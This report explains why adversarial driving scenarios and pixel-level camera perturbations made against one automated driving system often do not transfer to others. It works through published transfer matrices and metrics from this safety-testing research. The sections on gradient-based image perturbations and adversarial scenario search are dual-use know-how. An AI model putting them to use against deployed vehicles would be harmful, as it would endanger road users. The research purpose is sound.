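# Why adversarial driving scenarios often fail to transfer between autonomous vehicles, and how group-level and semantic-level generation tries to make them transfer

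## How adversarial scenarios are used to test automated driving

An adversarial driving scenario is a traffic situation deliberately sought out because it makes an automated driving system fail. The driving system is the software that turns sensor data, or a ready-made description of the traffic, into steering and braking. Testers call the vehicle it controls the ego vehicle. Failure usually means a collision, though some testers also count leaving the road or running a red light. Researchers and manufacturers generate these scenarios in simulators to find weaknesses before a vehicle reaches the road. A scenario generated against one driving system often has little effect on another. It transfers if it makes the second system fail more often than the unmodified situation does.

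### Why testers search for failures

Serious crashes are too rare for testers to simply drive and wait for them. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025, or about one every 91 million miles (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a test fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of over 11 billion miles for a demonstration at 95% significance and 80% power.

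Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless cars in several American cities, reports over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Injury-causing crashes are more common, so they allow a better one, and Waymo reports 82% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. But this evidence only becomes available after the cars are in service, and strictly speaking, the count has to restart with each new version of the software.

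With a simulator, testers don't have to wait for rare events to happen on the road. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, give the example of a child who runs into the lane after a ball. A fleet may go years without encountering this, but a tester can simulate it as often as they like, moving the child a little closer each time. Simulators are now the industry's default before road tests, according to *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025).

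### One cut-in at three levels

Testers need to describe driving situations at different levels of precision. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels that the field has widely adopted. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario expresses it as parameters, each with a range of values. Only a concrete scenario, which fixes every value, can be run.

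One example is the cut-in, in which another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the ego vehicle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, includes the cut-in as one of three critical situations, and its guidance lists the quantities that describe it. The table uses some of those quantities, with ranges and values chosen only for illustration.

| Level | The cut-in |
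| --- | --- |
| Functional | On a straight motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves over, close in front of the ego vehicle. |
| Logical | Ego speed 45–60 km/h; other car's speed 20–40 km/h; gap between the ego vehicle's front and the other car's rear 5–50 m; other car's sideways speed 0.5–2.0 m/s. |
| Concrete | Ego speed 60 km/h; other car's speed 40 km/h; gap 10 m; sideways speed 1.0 m/s. |

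*SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical modelling tool for scenarios, notes that the number of concrete scenarios a logical scenario yields depends on the number of parameters, the width of their ranges and the step size. With twenty values for each of its four parameters, this cut-in yields 160,000 concrete scenarios. At a minute each, simulating them would take one machine about sixteen weeks and cover only a single manoeuvre on a dry road. A competent driving system would handle most of them easily.

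### The search loop

So testers use the result of each run to choose the next one. For the cut-in, the loop goes like this:

1. The tester picks a start scenario, for instance the concrete one in the table. A recording of real traffic would also do.
2. The tester decides what may change and within what limits. Here the two speeds, the gap and the sideways speed may change, while the road and the weather stay as they are.
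3. The simulator runs the scenario with the driving system in control. At each small time step it passes the current situation to the system, receives steering and braking commands, and moves all the vehicles on.
4. A danger score grades the run. A common ingredient is time to collision: the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Ten metres at a closing speed of 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) gives 1.8 seconds, just under the 2 seconds below which the UN guidance sees a danger of collision in a cut-in. The lowest value during the run can serve as the score.
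5. A search algorithm proposes new values, and the loop returns to the third step until the system crashes or the computing budget runs out.

The score has to be graded because most early runs end without a crash, and a pass-or-fail score would not let the algorithm distinguish a near miss from an uneventful drive.

For the fifth step, Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of method. When only a few numbers may change, a genetic algorithm can combine parameters from two of the most dangerous runs so far, such as the gap from one and the speed from the other. This assumes that the combination will be more dangerous still, which isn't guaranteed. When the attacking vehicle's movement at every moment can change, there are too many numbers for this approach, and testers usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more.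 Here the program controls the attacking vehicle and is rewarded for endangering the ego vehicle.

Ding and colleagues write the aim of the whole search in one line:

θ̂ = arg max E[ g(F(x)) ], with x drawn from p_θ

Here x is a scenario (the road, the starting positions and the behaviour of other road users), F is the driving system, and g is the danger score. The generator p_θ produces scenarios according to its adjustable settings θ, and E is the average over those scenarios. The search looks for the θ that maximises the average danger score. Because F is the only driving system in the formula, the search aims only to raise the danger to that system, called the victim.

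The formula also does not require that the result be possible on a road. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, cites one practitioner who noted that critical scenarios from optimisation or AI can become unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving.

### The driving systems under test

F stands for very different things in different experiments. The simplest is a rule-based planner, which follows driving rules written by its programmers (keep a certain distance, brake when the gap closes too fast). In simulation, it typically receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle.

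A reinforcement-learning agent is a neural network that has learned to drive by trial and reward. The literature often names these agents after their training algorithms: SAC (soft actor-critic), PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). An SAC agent and a PPO agent may have the same inputs and nearly the same network and still drive differently. These agents are easy to obtain. The open-source test platform SafeBench, for example, supplies several already trained. These agents are distinct from the attackers in the previous section, which may use the same algorithms for the opposite purpose.

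Systems for real roads are usually larger. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical design as a modular stack. A sensing module collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Perception turns the data into lanes, traffic lights and objects. Planning predicts how the objects will move and chooses a path, which control converts into steering and braking. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, which began at Nagoya University, are open-source examples. An end-to-end network replaces perception, planning and control with a single trained model that turns sensor data into driving commands or, in some designs, a planned path.

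The categories overlap, since a modular stack may contain a rule-based planner. What a system receives as input matters most for transfer. An attack on camera images cannot affect a planner that receives exact positions instead, but a car that cuts in sharply can cause problems for any of these systems.

### From source to target

The source is the driving system that a scenario was generated against, and the target is the system that testers later try it on. What testers transfer between the two depends on how the simulation treats the traffic.

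In an open-loop test, the driving system plans once and the traffic follows a fixed course. In a closed-loop test, the driving system and the traffic keep reacting to each other. Many simulator tests fall in between, with a driving system that reacts at every step and other vehicles that follow paths the tester set beforehand. For fixed paths, Li and colleagues write the next state of the traffic as a function of its current state alone, s_{i+1} = π(s_i). For reactive traffic, the next state also depends on the state q of the ego vehicle, s_{i+1} = π(q_i, s_i).

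*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) notes that the 2018 definition of a "concrete scenario" leaves open whether it fixes only the starting conditions or the entire sequence of events. An entire sequence includes the source vehicle's path, which testers must remove before they can use the scenario to test a target vehicle. They may then keep the fixed paths of the other vehicles, or keep only the starting scene and have programs drive those vehicles. A target may avoid a crash in the first version but crash in the second, so a claim that a scenario transfers means little without knowing which version the testers ran.

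Sometimes the tester cannot run the search against the intended system. Many attack methods need gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and manufacturers seldom give testers enough access to their software to compute them. Ding and colleagues mention two ways around this. The tester can query the system many times and estimate the gradient from its outputs, or train a surrogate, a model that imitates the system and that the tester can inspect. The second method relies on transfer, because the scenarios are generated against the surrogate (the source) and then used on the real system (the target).

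*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows how specific such scenarios can be to the planner used to generate them. The researchers built surrogates of two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, used each surrogate to generate dangerous scenes, and then trained each planner further on each set. The attacks against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats, while those against SparseDrive were spread over cut-ins, head-on threats and braking by the vehicle in front. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 points after training on SparseDrive's. These figures measure how much the scenes help in training, not how often they make the other planner crash, but they suggest that a good part of what the search finds is specific to the planner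 it targets.

### The 2022 conjecture

Ding and colleagues end their survey with five challenges for scenario generation. Fidelity means that a scenario could happen in real traffic, efficiency means that the search finds rare dangers without wasting runs, and diversity means that it finds many different ones. Controllability is the ability to produce a requested scenario. The survey discusses the remaining challenge, transferability, in a single paragraph.

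Pixel-level attacks slightly change the pixel values of the camera image but leave the traffic situation as it is. According to the survey, such an attack "only works for the target victim". For better transfer, the survey says, "It is believed that the attack should happen at group level" or at semantic level. A semantic-level attack changes meaningful features of the scene, such as objects, manoeuvres or the cause of the danger. The survey does not define "group", and later work has used the word for groups of pixels, of attacking vehicles and of victims.

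The survey supports this claim with one citation for each level and an imagined case in which a vehicle trained to hit one car meets another that takes a different route. It reports no experiment, so the claim is a conjecture and "believed" is the right word for it. Testing it would mean generating scenarios at each level against one system, running them on others, and counting the failures.

Even then, a method could do well by one standard of transferability and badly by another. The survey's list of challenges includes the need for scenarios that are "variable for different AVs", which suggests scenarios that change to suit each car. In the later paragraph, transferability means that the samples also apply to other algorithms, which suggests scenarios that work unchanged on every car.

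### Who needs scenarios that transfer

Outside testers, such as university groups and safety institutes, can rarely run thousands of simulations against a company's current software, so they search for adversarial scenarios on an open system or a surrogate and hope that the results carry over to the company's software.

Manufacturers have full access to their own systems, but the systems keep changing. *In the Driver's Seat* describes how practitioners continuously extend their scenario collections with road data and generated cases. Each software update is in effect a new target for the whole collection. This year's planner may handle a scenario that last year's failed because the weakness is gone, or only because the car now arrives half a second later. The approval form in UNECE's lane-keeping regulation has a field for the software's identification, so versions matter to approval authorities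 too.

Some regulators apply the same tests to many manufacturers. The lane-keeping regulation gives every manufacturer the same guidance on cut-ins, worked through at fixed ego speeds from 20 to 60 km/h. In France, the transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2025) foresees about ten "essential" scenarios that all use cases must face. Neither is an adversarial search against a particular car, but a regulator that wanted to add generated scenarios to such a set would need them to be hard for more than the one system they were generated against.

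It is uncertain how much regulators will rely on common tests. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require makers to validate their systems through simulation, track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, when the drafts came up in March, the Japanese co-chair of the responsible working group explained that they rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A maker that argues its own safety case can tailor its tests to its own car. Some researchers want more tailoring of this kind. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) criticizes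 test suites built from fixed templates because testers cannot easily adapt them to stress a specific vehicle.

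## What counts as transfer and how it is measured

An adversarial scenario transfers if it makes a driving system it wasn't designed for fail more often than the unmodified scenario does. This comparison is easy to skip, but a high crash rate alone doesn't show transfer, because a weak system also crashes often in ordinary traffic.

A single run usually ends in either failure or success, so testers measure transfer over a set of scenarios. Write r_T(X) for the share of scenarios in a set X on which the target T fails. If X_0 is a set of unmodified scenes and X_S is the same set after a search against the source S, the attack transfers when

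r_T(X_S) > r_T(X_0)

### Four procedures called transfer

Researchers use the word for at least four procedures, and success in one doesn't imply success in another.

The most literal test of transfer is replay, in which the target faces the same fixed paths that the other vehicles took in the attack on the source. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated 100 cases of left turns across oncoming traffic against the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot, then replayed them on six other driving systems.

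A tester can also reuse the trained program that steers the attacking vehicle, rather than the path the vehicle took. The same program may then approach a new car by a different route. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an attacker against one planner and ran it without retraining against two others. A careful human driver, as modelled for the UN lane-keeping regulation, would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions with the original planner, and 87.8% and 86.0% of those with the new ones.

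This is a share of collisions, though, not of runs. Suppose one planner crashes in 80 runs out of 100, 71 of them avoidably, and another crashes in only 10, 9 of them avoidably. The shares are 89% and 90%, yet the attack hardly works on the second planner. So the result shows that the attacker went on causing the right kind of collision, but not how often. (Xiao and colleagues also speak of transfer when they move the attacker to Chinese highways and German roundabouts, which changes the roads and not the car.)

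Regeneration means running the search again for each new car. *KG-ASG* (2026) describes a generator that tests a scenario on a given planner, then revises the scenario up to five times using the path the ego vehicle drove, the type of failure and the smallest distance between the vehicles. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) feeds the ego vehicle's planned path into the generator. With a simple planner that holds a constant velocity, the rate of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 8.00% in recorded traffic to 17.25% in the generated scenes. Regeneration carries only the method from car to car. Each planner faces scenarios made for it, so the results don't show how those scenarios would affect another planner.

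Finally, developers can train one car on scenarios made for another, as in the experiment with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. A car may learn from a scenario that would never have made it crash.

Only replay and the reuse of a trained attacker test whether the attack itself transfers. The first of the two standards in the survey by Ding and colleagues describes regeneration, and the second fits replay.

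Replaying a scenario exposes both tested cars to the same traffic, which makes the comparison fair, but the attacking vehicle cannot adjust if the target arrives a second late. Reusing a trained attacker allows it to adjust, but the two tested cars then no longer face the same concrete scenario.

### Transfer gain

A rise in failures is hard to judge on its own. Ten extra failures per hundred scenes is a lot if an attack made for the target would have added twelve, and not much if it would have added forty. Transfer gain puts the two side by side:

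transfer gain from S to T = (r_T(X_S) − r_T(X_0)) / (r_T(X_T) − r_T(X_0))

X_T is the same set of scenes after a search against the target itself. The ratio was calculated for this report from published failure rates and is not an established measure.

A gain of 1 means that the target fails as often under the transferred attack as under one made for it, and a gain of 0 means that it fails only as often as in the unmodified scenes. The gain is negative if the target fails less often than in those scenes. A gain above 1 means that the search against the target missed dangerous scenarios that the search against the source found.

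The calculation needs three failure rates for the same target, all measured from the same starting scenes and with the same definition of failure.

### The AdvSim matrix

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) reports all three rates for four driving systems. The systems are old, but the experiment is still a good one to work through because little is missing from it.

AdvSim starts from recordings of real traffic in North American cities and changes the path of one nearby vehicle. (Wang and colleagues also tried up to five attackers, but not in the transfer test.) It goes like this:

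1. The program samples many possible paths for the attacking vehicle. It discards those that leave the road, hit another road user or collide with the path that the human driver of the ego vehicle took in the recording, so at least one safe way through remains.
2. A search algorithm picks a path. Wang and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from the runs so far where a high danger score is likely, and allowed it 75 tries per scene.
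3. A lidar simulator redraws the sensor data, so that the driving system detects the vehicle in its new place and loses sight of whatever the vehicle now hides.
4. The driving system receives one second of lidar data and plans the next five seconds.
5. The program moves the ego vehicle along its plan and everyone else along their fixed paths, and scores the result.

This is an open-loop test. The driving system fails if its plan leads to a collision with any road user within five seconds, including those that AdvSim did not move.

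IL, the simplest of the four systems, imitates human driving by predicting the ego vehicle's future positions directly from lidar and map data. NMP (neural motion planner) assigns a cost to each place the car could go. PLT detects other road users and predicts their motion, then plans with a learned weighting of safety costs. P3 predicts which parts of the road will be occupied and plans around them.

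Wang and colleagues generated a set of scenes against each of four systems and ran each set on all four. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision. Bold figures are for scenes run on the system they were generated against.

| Scenes generated against | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No system (unmodified) | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| IL | **25.2** | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
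| NMP | 24.9 | **42.2** | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | **31.6** | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | **32.0** |

On average, an attack made for the target added 18.9 percentage points to its collision rate. A borrowed attack added 4.1.

The row for PLT shows why the unmodified scenes matter. IL and NMP collided in almost the same share of the modified scenes, 21.2% and 21.5%, but the attack transferred better to NMP. It raised NMP's collision rate by 7.0 points and IL's by only 0.8, because IL already collided in 20.4% of the unmodified scenes.

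For the attack on P3 when run on NMP, the transfer gain is (24.2 − 14.5) / (42.2 − 14.5) = 0.35. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Source | Target IL | Target NMP | Target PLT | Target P3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IL | 1 | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| NMP | 0.94 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| PLT | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| P3 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1 |

The two largest gains, 0.94 and 1.25, are also the least reliable. Both have IL as the target, and the attack made for IL raised its collision rate by only 4.8 points, or about 20 of the 409 test scenes. Five more or fewer collisions on the borrowed set would therefore shift the gain by about 0.25. It's safer to conclude that the search against IL was weak than that attacks made for P3 are especially effective against IL.

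For targets other than IL, the gains range from −0.13 to 0.52, and most are at or below 0.25, so transfer is partial at best.

PLT and P3 collided less often in scenes generated against IL than in the unmodified scenes. For P3 the difference is 1.7 points, or about seven scenes, and Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it could be chance. The choice of scenes may also explain the lower collision rates, because they used the stretch of each recording in which traffic left the ego vehicle the least room. Moving one vehicle in such a tight scene can make it easier for a system that the search wasn't targeting.

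### Why transfer is lopsided

Transfer from P3 to PLT (0.52) is much stronger than from PLT to P3 (0.20). Wang and colleagues say that scenes generated against "the more robust P3 system" transfer best, where "robust" means that P3 had the fewest collisions in unmodified traffic.

One plausible explanation is that a careless planner crashes after small disturbances that other planners handle easily, so the search stops at something trivial. Against a careful planner, the search has to find a situation that is difficult in itself. The averages roughly fit this explanation. Attacks on P3 raised the collision rates of the other three systems by 8.6 points, attacks on PLT and NMP raised them by 4.1 each, and attacks on IL lowered them by 0.6.

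With four systems, though, other explanations are hard to rule out. The attack on IL barely worked on IL itself, so there was little to transfer. But an attack's strength against its own victim can't fully explain how well it transfers, since the attack on NMP was the strongest by that measure and still transferred half as well as the attack on P3. Shared parts may also matter, since PLT's detection and prediction used the same network backbone as P3. If so, attacks on PLT should have done better against P3 than they did.

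If the pattern holds more widely, an outside tester who needs a surrogate should choose the best driving system available, even if it is harder to attack.

The pattern also depends on what counts as failure. Wang and colleagues measured how far each plan had strayed from the human driver's path after five seconds. By that measure, the gain from P3 to PLT falls from 0.52 to 0.06, and the gain from P3 to IL falls from 1.25 to −0.18. The gain from IL to P3 rises from −0.07 to 0.22. An attack can push a second car off its usual path without making it crash, or make it crash while it stays close to the path a human would have driven.

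These measurements are all open loop. *KG-ASG* warns against judging closed-loop scenarios by open-loop attack rates, because a planner that reacts can brake, swerve or replan. A closed-loop version of the matrix would probably show fewer collisions overall, but it's unclear whether the transferred attacks would lose more of their effect than the tailored ones.

### Challenger's pairwise test

In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025; conference proceedings 2026) ran a similar comparison on four newer systems, UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. All four are end-to-end networks that plan the next three seconds from camera images.

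Challenger takes a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and turns a randomly chosen vehicle into the attacker. A diffusion model, which converts random noise step by step into a plausible path, proposes paths for the attacker. Paths score higher if they pass close to the ego vehicle without touching it. Challenger adds some noise to the best paths, cleans them up with the diffusion model, and scores them again, repeating this cycle for several rounds. Like AdvSim, it drops any scene in which the ego vehicle could not safely follow its recorded path. A second model then renders the scene as video from six cameras.

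This search does not use a driving system. Xu and colleagues considered scoring each candidate by its effect on a surrogate, but they would have had to render every candidate, and rendering already takes nearly half of the roughly fourteen minutes needed to produce each finished scene.

The resulting scenes were hard for all four models. Each scene contains about 39 samples, which are moments when the model makes a new plan. The average share of samples with a planned collision rose from 0.32% to 3.95% for UniAD, from 0.37% to 7.05% for VAD, from 0.16% to 1.03% for SparseDrive and from 0.16% to 1.67% for DiffusionDrive. The lower figures come from the original scenes redrawn by the same video model, so artificial-looking images cannot explain the rise. This is a good comparison, but it has no source model, because Challenger had not aimed the scenes at any of the four models.

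The transfer test uses a source model, called the surrogate, to filter scenes after they are generated. Xu and colleagues generated a pool of scenes and kept those in which a surrogate failed, meaning that it planned a collision in at least one sample. They then ran the other three models on those scenes and applied the same definition of failure. The table gives the percentage of kept scenes that each model failed.

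| Scenes kept because this model failed | UniAD | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | – | 81.5 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
| VAD | 68.8 | – | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| SparseDrive | 44.7 | 59.6 | – | 85.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 51.0 | 56.0 | 80.0 | – |

Xu and colleagues conclude that current end-to-end systems may share vulnerabilities. Their percentages are far higher than AdvSim's, which ranged from 6.8 to 26.4 for attacks generated against one system and tested on another.

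Part of their conclusion is sound, which is clearest from the columns. SparseDrive failed 80.0% of the scenes that had defeated DiffusionDrive, but only 51.9% of those that had defeated UniAD. The victim is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the choice of surrogate. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive seem to share more weaknesses with each other than with UniAD. The percentages don't show how much the filter raised the failure rate.

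### How transfer rates become inflated

Calculating that rise requires each model's failure rate on the whole pool before filtering, but Xu and colleagues report neither that rate nor the size of the pool. Depending on the pool's size, UniAD's published failure rate of 44.7% on the scenes that SparseDrive failed is compatible with no transfer at all or with strong transfer. The percentages in the table fit a pool in which UniAD failed 81 scenes. If the pool held 156 scenes, as many as their published dataset, UniAD would have failed 52% of them without any filter, and keeping only the scenes that SparseDrive failed would have lowered that rate to 44.7%. If the pool held 400, the unfiltered rate would have been 20%, and the filter would have more than doubled it.

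The left-turn test by Ruan and colleagues has the same gap. CARLA's autopilot, the source, crashed in 11% of the cases generated against it, while the targets crashed in 15% to 88%. The target with the highest rate, a PPO agent, is more likely to be bad at left turns than to be eight times as vulnerable to the attack as the system it was made for. Another target, a rule-based agent, crashed in 77% of these cases and in 77% of the cases from an older generator, KING, which would be an odd coincidence if the attacks caused most of the crashes. Running the same left turns without an attacker would show how often each agent crashes on its own.

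In their main experiment, Ruan and colleagues generated scenarios against an SAC agent and reported a mean collision rate of 89.3% over SAC, PPO and TD3 agents as a sign that the failures transfer. That mean includes SAC, the source agent, but only the rates for the other two agents bear on transfer. For the left turn, those rates were still high, at 83% for PPO and 85% for TD3, compared with 99% for SAC. Ruan and colleagues list as a limitation that selecting scenarios with a surrogate may favour the kinds of failure that this surrogate is prone to.

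Counting a scene as failed after one bad sample also raises the pairwise transfer percentages. Suppose each sample has an independent 2% chance of containing a planned collision. Over 39 samples, a model would fail 1 − 0.98³⁹, or 55%, of all scenes. Scenes would then appear to transfer 55% of the time between two models that have nothing in common except this error rate. Real failures cluster within a scene, so the true effect is smaller.

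Filtering scenarios can make them appear to transfer even when a baseline exists. *SafeBench* (2022) tested 3,140 generated scenarios on four driving algorithms and kept the 2,352 that caused collisions for at least two of them. It describes the selected scenarios as having "high transferability across AD algorithms", but the selection rule guarantees this for those four algorithms.

Selecting scenarios by their results can raise the measured crash rate even when the scenarios themselves make no difference. Suppose four algorithms each crash at random in half of all scenarios, and a tester keeps only the scenarios that defeat at least two of them. About 69% of the scenarios remain, and the average crash rate in those is 64%. If the tester runs them again, the rate drops back to 50%, which is also the rate for a fifth algorithm that played no part in the selection.

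Someone who wants a compact set of hard scenarios for many cars may reasonably filter for the ones that several cars failed. But the evidence that the set transfers has to come from testing it on a system that wasn't used to select the scenarios.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) comes closer to a clean measurement. For each simulation platform, it compares planners on 100 generated scenarios and on the 100 unedited scenes they came from. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the generated scenarios, with confidence intervals entirely above zero. A reactive planner, run in a different simulation framework, failed 8% of the generated scenarios and 1% of the unedited scenes, a difference of 7 points (confidence interval 2 to 12).

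The intervals are wide when the results are split by manoeuvre. For cut-ins on one platform, the rise for one of the learned planners was 4 points, with an interval from −3 to 16, so the experiment doesn't show whether the generated cut-ins were harder for that planner than the original traffic. Most of the gaps between borrowed attacks and unmodified scenes in the AdvSim matrix are about this size.

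Two methods' transfer rates are comparable only if both were allowed to change the traffic by a similar amount, because larger changes tend to cause more failures in any car. In the same experiment, a competing method made the learned planners fail more often on nuScenes scenes than the researchers' own method did, but it moved the attacking vehicle by a median of 23.7 metres, against 9.4 for theirs. When the researchers raised their method's severity setting, its scenarios reached the same failure rate.

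## Why changes to pixels are tied to one model

A pixel-level attack usually changes the camera image too little for a person to notice, but it can cause many more collisions. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) changed the colour values of front-camera images by at most 8 levels out of 255, and the share of scenes in which the planner DiffusionDrive caused a collision rose from 1% to 38%. Such a change usually affects a second network far less because of how attackers find the change.

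### Following one network's gradient

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss instead. For a small change δ to an image x, the rise is approximately

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The image is a list of n colour values, and g is the gradient of the loss, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as value i rises. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the loss most by increasing each value by ε where gᵢ is positive and decreasing it by ε where gᵢ is negative. Each change raises the loss only slightly, but the increases add up over the 4.3 million values in one camera image in the DiffusionDrive experiment.

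A second network has a different gradient, h, so the same δ changes its loss by about h · δ. The attacker chose the signs in δ to match g, so some terms of h · δ are positive and others negative, and they tend to cancel.

An example with two pixels shows this. Suppose an attack can change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.1. Model A's loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness added to either pixel. Model B's loss rises by 2 per unit for the first pixel and falls by 2 per unit for the second. The attack on A brightens both pixels by 0.1, which raises A's loss by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 but changes B's by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The table adds a third model, C, whose response to brightness lies between those of A and B.

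| Model | Gradient | Loss change from A's attack (+0.1, +0.1) | Loss change from an attack made for this model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 2) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | (2, −2) | 0 | +0.4 |
| C | (3, −1) | +0.2 | +0.4 |

B is no more robust than A. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second would raise B's loss by 0.4 and leave A's unchanged.

If the attacker limits the overall length of δ, and not each value separately, the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

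(rise in B's loss from A's attack) / (rise from B's own attack) ≈ g · h / (|g| |h|)

This is the counterpart of transfer gain, with loss in place of failures. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when an attack on A would help B. Two random directions in a space of 4.3 million dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.0005, positive or negative, so networks with nothing in common would share almost no weaknesses of this kind. The gradients of networks that learned similar tasks from similar images probably align to some degree.

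The formula only holds for small steps. Strong attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient of A's loss at each one, which may fit the result even more closely to A.

An attack can also raise a planner's loss without causing a crash. DiffusionDrive and the other planners in *Off the Rails* score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the one with the highest score, so the car's path changes only when a different candidate scores highest. Suppose a safe path leads a dangerous one by 1.0 points, and an attack made for this planner shifts the gap by 1.2, enough to change the choice. An attack made for another model that has half the effect shifts the gap by only 0.6, and the car drives exactly as before. A planner with a narrower gap could still switch to the dangerous path under the weaker attack, so the formula can't predict failure rates by itself.

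Bouzidi and colleagues measured gradient alignment, but only within the same planner. They compared the gradient that each attack follows with the gradient of a loss built to represent collisions. Their own attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 on one recorded drive and 0.50 on another, while an older attack, which raises the planner's training loss, had values of about zero. The better-aligned attack caused more collisions on all four planners. But the older one still raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 21%, so alignment measured this way doesn't fully explain why attacks cause collisions. The gradient explanation for transfer between planners is an inference from the mathematics, and transfer tests can show only whether the results are consistent with it.

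### Preprocessing and architecture

The gradient depends on every stage between the camera image and the loss. By the chain rule, it is a product with one factor for each stage:

g = Rᵀ Bᵀ s

R describes how preprocessing, such as cropping and resizing, turns camera values into network inputs. The backbone is the part of the network that extracts features from the image. B describes how those features change with the inputs, and s describes how the loss changes with the features. A difference in any of the three can change the gradient's direction.

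Resizing alone can remove an attack. Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels. A planner whose network takes the full-size image receives all four changes. If another planner first shrinks the image by averaging those four pixels into one, the changes cancel and its network receives the same value as it would without the attack.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) report in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that a filter averaging each pixel with its neighbours restored image classifiers' accuracy to as much as about 70% on images altered by a simple gradient attack. They then placed the filter inside the network and ran their own attack on the two together, which succeeded nearly every time. The filter changed the gradient but didn't make the network robust, because an attacker who knew about the filter could follow the new gradient.

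Smoothing helps some planners more than others. When Bouzidi and colleagues smoothed the attacked images, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 44% to 27%. The rate for GTRS-DP, one of three planners in the GTRS family, stayed at about 54%.

DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners differ at every stage. According to the paper's account of its transfer results, DiffusionDrive shrinks the camera images to 256 × 1,024 pixels and processes them with a ResNet-34 backbone, while the GTRS planners use 512 × 2,048 pixels, four times as many, and a VoVNet-99 backbone. The paper's description of the set-up gives 256 × 1,024 for both, so it's unclear how much of the difference in behaviour comes from resolution. DiffusionDrive then refines 20 candidate paths in two steps and scores them. GTRS-DP scores 4,096 preset paths, GTRS-Aug 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether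 each path would lead to a collision or leave the road.

### Transfer between planners

To test transfer, Bouzidi and colleagues made one fixed perturbation for each of the four planners. They added each one to every front-camera frame of the planner it was made for. They then tested it unchanged on the other three planners, for a total of twelve pairs of source and target.

They report near-zero transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family but give no figures for these pairs. Some of the effect carried over within the GTRS family. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision for two of the targets. Bold figures are for perturbations run on the planner they were made for.

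| Perturbation made for | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No planner (clean images) | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| GTRS-DP | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| GTRS-Aug | **30.4** | 7.6 |
| GTRS-Dense | 15.2 | **20.3** |

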